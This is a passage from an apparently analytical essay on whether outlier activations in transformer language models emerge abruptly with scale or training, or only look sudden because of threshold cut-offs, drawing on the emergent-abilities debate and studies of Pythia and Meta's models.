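| 0.4B | 3.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1B | 5.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
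| 2B | 6.2 | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| 4B | 7.6 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10B | 10.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 20B | 12.3 | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 40B | 15.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nothing special happens to these imaginary models at any size, but each cut-off produces its own threshold. Doubling the cut-off moves the threshold to models ten times larger. Zhao proves that, in general, if a score improves smoothly but a test reports only whether the score has passed some level, the reported result jumps at that level.

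The choice of cut-off has had a large effect on results for real models too. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered theirs, the number of channels counted as outliers in one model rose from zero to six.

However, the simple version of this explanation doesn't fit the models next to the jump. It could apply to GPT-2, where the typical outlier is between 6 and 9 and many values may fall just short of the threshold. In GPT-J, the median magnitude is 17. A spread of 20% around that is about 14 to 20, so every layer should pass the threshold, but 38% of them don't. The explanation also doesn't fit Meta's 2.7-billion-parameter model, where the median is 16 and 48% of layers have no outliers.

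A cut-off could still be responsible for the jump if the channel's size varies much more between layers, for example if it is 17 in most of them and 5 in the rest. The published quartiles can't rule this out because they include only values of at least 6. Recalculating coverage for the same models with cut-offs of 3 and 12 would help. If the jump stayed the same size, the cut-off could not be the cause.

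### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about what language models can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In their examples, performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it, which they describe as a phase transition. The size at which this happens can differ between model families. On a test of short arithmetic problems, it was 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues add that better training data might lower the threshold.

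*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden new ability.

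Wei and colleagues had already considered this possibility. On six tasks, they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer.

Later work found sharp changes in performance even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, this means that exam performance changes sharply as perplexity falls, whereas outliers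 supposedly emerge smoothly.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticizes the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as emergent. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% show an obvious jump at the end, but their emergence score is only 8.5 (the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10), which is below the threshold.

The same calculation works for outlier coverage in the ten models from 2022. Coverage rises by 75 points, and the median step, ignoring direction, is 10 points whether one orders the models by size or by perplexity, so the score is 7.5 either way. The score doesn't account for how far apart the models are on each axis, but it doesn't support the idea that the change is sudden along one axis and gradual along the other.

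Schaeffer and colleagues change the score plotted on the vertical axis while keeping the model's outputs fixed. Dettmers and colleagues instead change the horizontal axis, from model size to perplexity, and keep the same measure of outliers. Applying the mirage argument to outliers would mean replacing coverage with a measure that has no cut-off.

The published data offer two rough substitutes, which give different results. Median magnitude, calculated without values below 6, jumps from 16 to 40 between Meta's models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The harm from 8-bit arithmetic barely changes between those two models, and it is still slightly less at 6.7 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion.

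A cut-off can also be useful even if it exaggerates a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of score depends partly on what it means to master a task. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is no use to someone who needs the correct answer. The cut-off of 6 also has a practical meaning, because Dettmers and colleagues chose it to prevent the harm from quantization. But the number of layers containing values that large doesn't measure how much those values damage the model.

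### Abrupt changes during training

A model could also change abruptly during training, whether or not there is a threshold in size. The best-known case is grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Zhao describes how internal measures in such networks improve gradually between these two points, so a jump in test results doesn't imply a jump inside the model.

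Hong and Hong looked for transitions in a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it with five random seeds and sampled its text throughout training. Around epochs 230 to 250, several statistics changed together, but the training loss showed no sign of the change. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters.

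The agreement between seeds suggests that the event is real, but its sharpness may come from the method. The team usually took the model's most likely next character, so a small change in probabilities could change the output. A word also counted as correct only if every letter was right. Like the cut-off for outliers, both steps can make a gradual change look sudden. The experiment didn't test whether larger models change more sharply, and it didn't measure activations.

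Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked at hidden states directly. They describe each document, at each layer, by two numbers:

$$u = \frac{|\boldsymbol{\delta}|^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbf{C}^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbf{C})^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbf{C}^2}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between the document's average hidden state and the average for other documents, and $\mathbf{C}$ measures how the document's tokens vary around their own average. A large $u$ means documents are easy to tell apart, and $d_C$ is roughly the number of directions in which the tokens vary. In eight trained models, the deeper layers all ended up in the same region of $u$ and $d_C$, which the team calls the working phase.

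The team then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the working phase jumped from almost none to the vast majority. This share counts the states on one side of a boundary, so steady movement across it could look like a jump. A second measure, of how far each layer continues the previous layer's movement, doesn't use a boundary, and it also changed abruptly, in this case by dropping. A third measure, of how quickly nearby states converge from layer to layer, changed without a jump.

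This is some of the better evidence for an abrupt internal change during training, but it isn't evidence about outliers. Song and colleagues left out the first few tokens and any others with extremely large hidden states, which removes most of the massive activations. Their method would also miss a channel that is large at every token. If a channel is −40 everywhere, subtracting the averages leaves zero, so the channel doesn't affect $u$ or $d_C$.

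Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted smooth curves to outliers in Pythia. The curves suggest gradual growth, but the checkpoints were too far apart to reveal a change between steps 256 and 512. Even the late alignment of SwiGLU vectors that Fishman and colleagues observed took up to 85 billion tokens.

Fahradyan and colleagues may have found an example of the change of quality that Dettmers describes. They found that as massive activations grow during training, the model's output starts to depend on its input in a simpler way near the training examples, and the model becomes more robust to small disturbances of its token embeddings. These changes closely follow the growth of massive activations, which suggests that they are connected but not that the growth is abrupt. Fahradyan and colleagues describe massive activations as a late development, whereas the leading channels in Pythia-410M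 were in place after 3% of training.

None of these studies applied the 2022 coverage rule to successive checkpoints. Pythia-6.9B would suit this test because it is about the right size and its checkpoints are public. If outliers spread to all its layers within a few hundred steps, that would be a sudden change at a fixed model size.

### The best case for keeping the term

Several measures did change together in Meta's models between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of layers with outliers nearly doubled, and the share of token positions with them quadrupled. The median outlier grew 2.5 times larger, after shrinking slightly across the three smaller models. That reversal looks like the change in the law of growth that a second-order transition requires. In OPT, another Meta family, accuracy at 8 bits also broke down from 6.7 billion parameters. That loss of accuracy is hard to explain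 by an arbitrary cut-off for outliers, though such a cut-off could explain the jump in the shares of layers and token positions.

Coordination between layers also resembles a real phase transition. In a magnet, each atom has a direction, and below the critical temperature most of them line up. In a transformer, one could find the largest channel in each layer, then calculate the share of layers in which the most common one is largest. That share would make a good order parameter, because it needs no cut-off and doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations. Elhage and colleagues' experiment with rotations suggests that coordination matters, since outliers almost disappeared when the layers had no axes in common.

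Layers may agree without coordinating, however, because a large value that one block writes stays in the hidden state. In a model with 32 blocks, a value written by the twelfth block reaches 20 others, or about 62% of the total, while one written by the first block reaches 31, or 97%. A single block could therefore produce most of the jump in coverage.

The effect of the training recipe is only weak evidence against a phase shift. Ahmadian and colleagues present outliers as a counter-example to emergence through scale alone, because their 52-billion-parameter model lost almost no performance when quantized to 8 bits. He and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models of different designs, and only one developed extreme outliers. These results show that size isn't the only cause, but a phase shift can depend on more than one variable, as the boiling point of water depends on pressure.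 Each recipe could have a sharp threshold at a different size, possibly one larger than anyone has tested.

In that case, 6.7 billion parameters would be at most an upper limit on the critical size for the recipe Meta used for its Fairseq models. Establishing even that would require training more models between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters with the same recipe and several random seeds.
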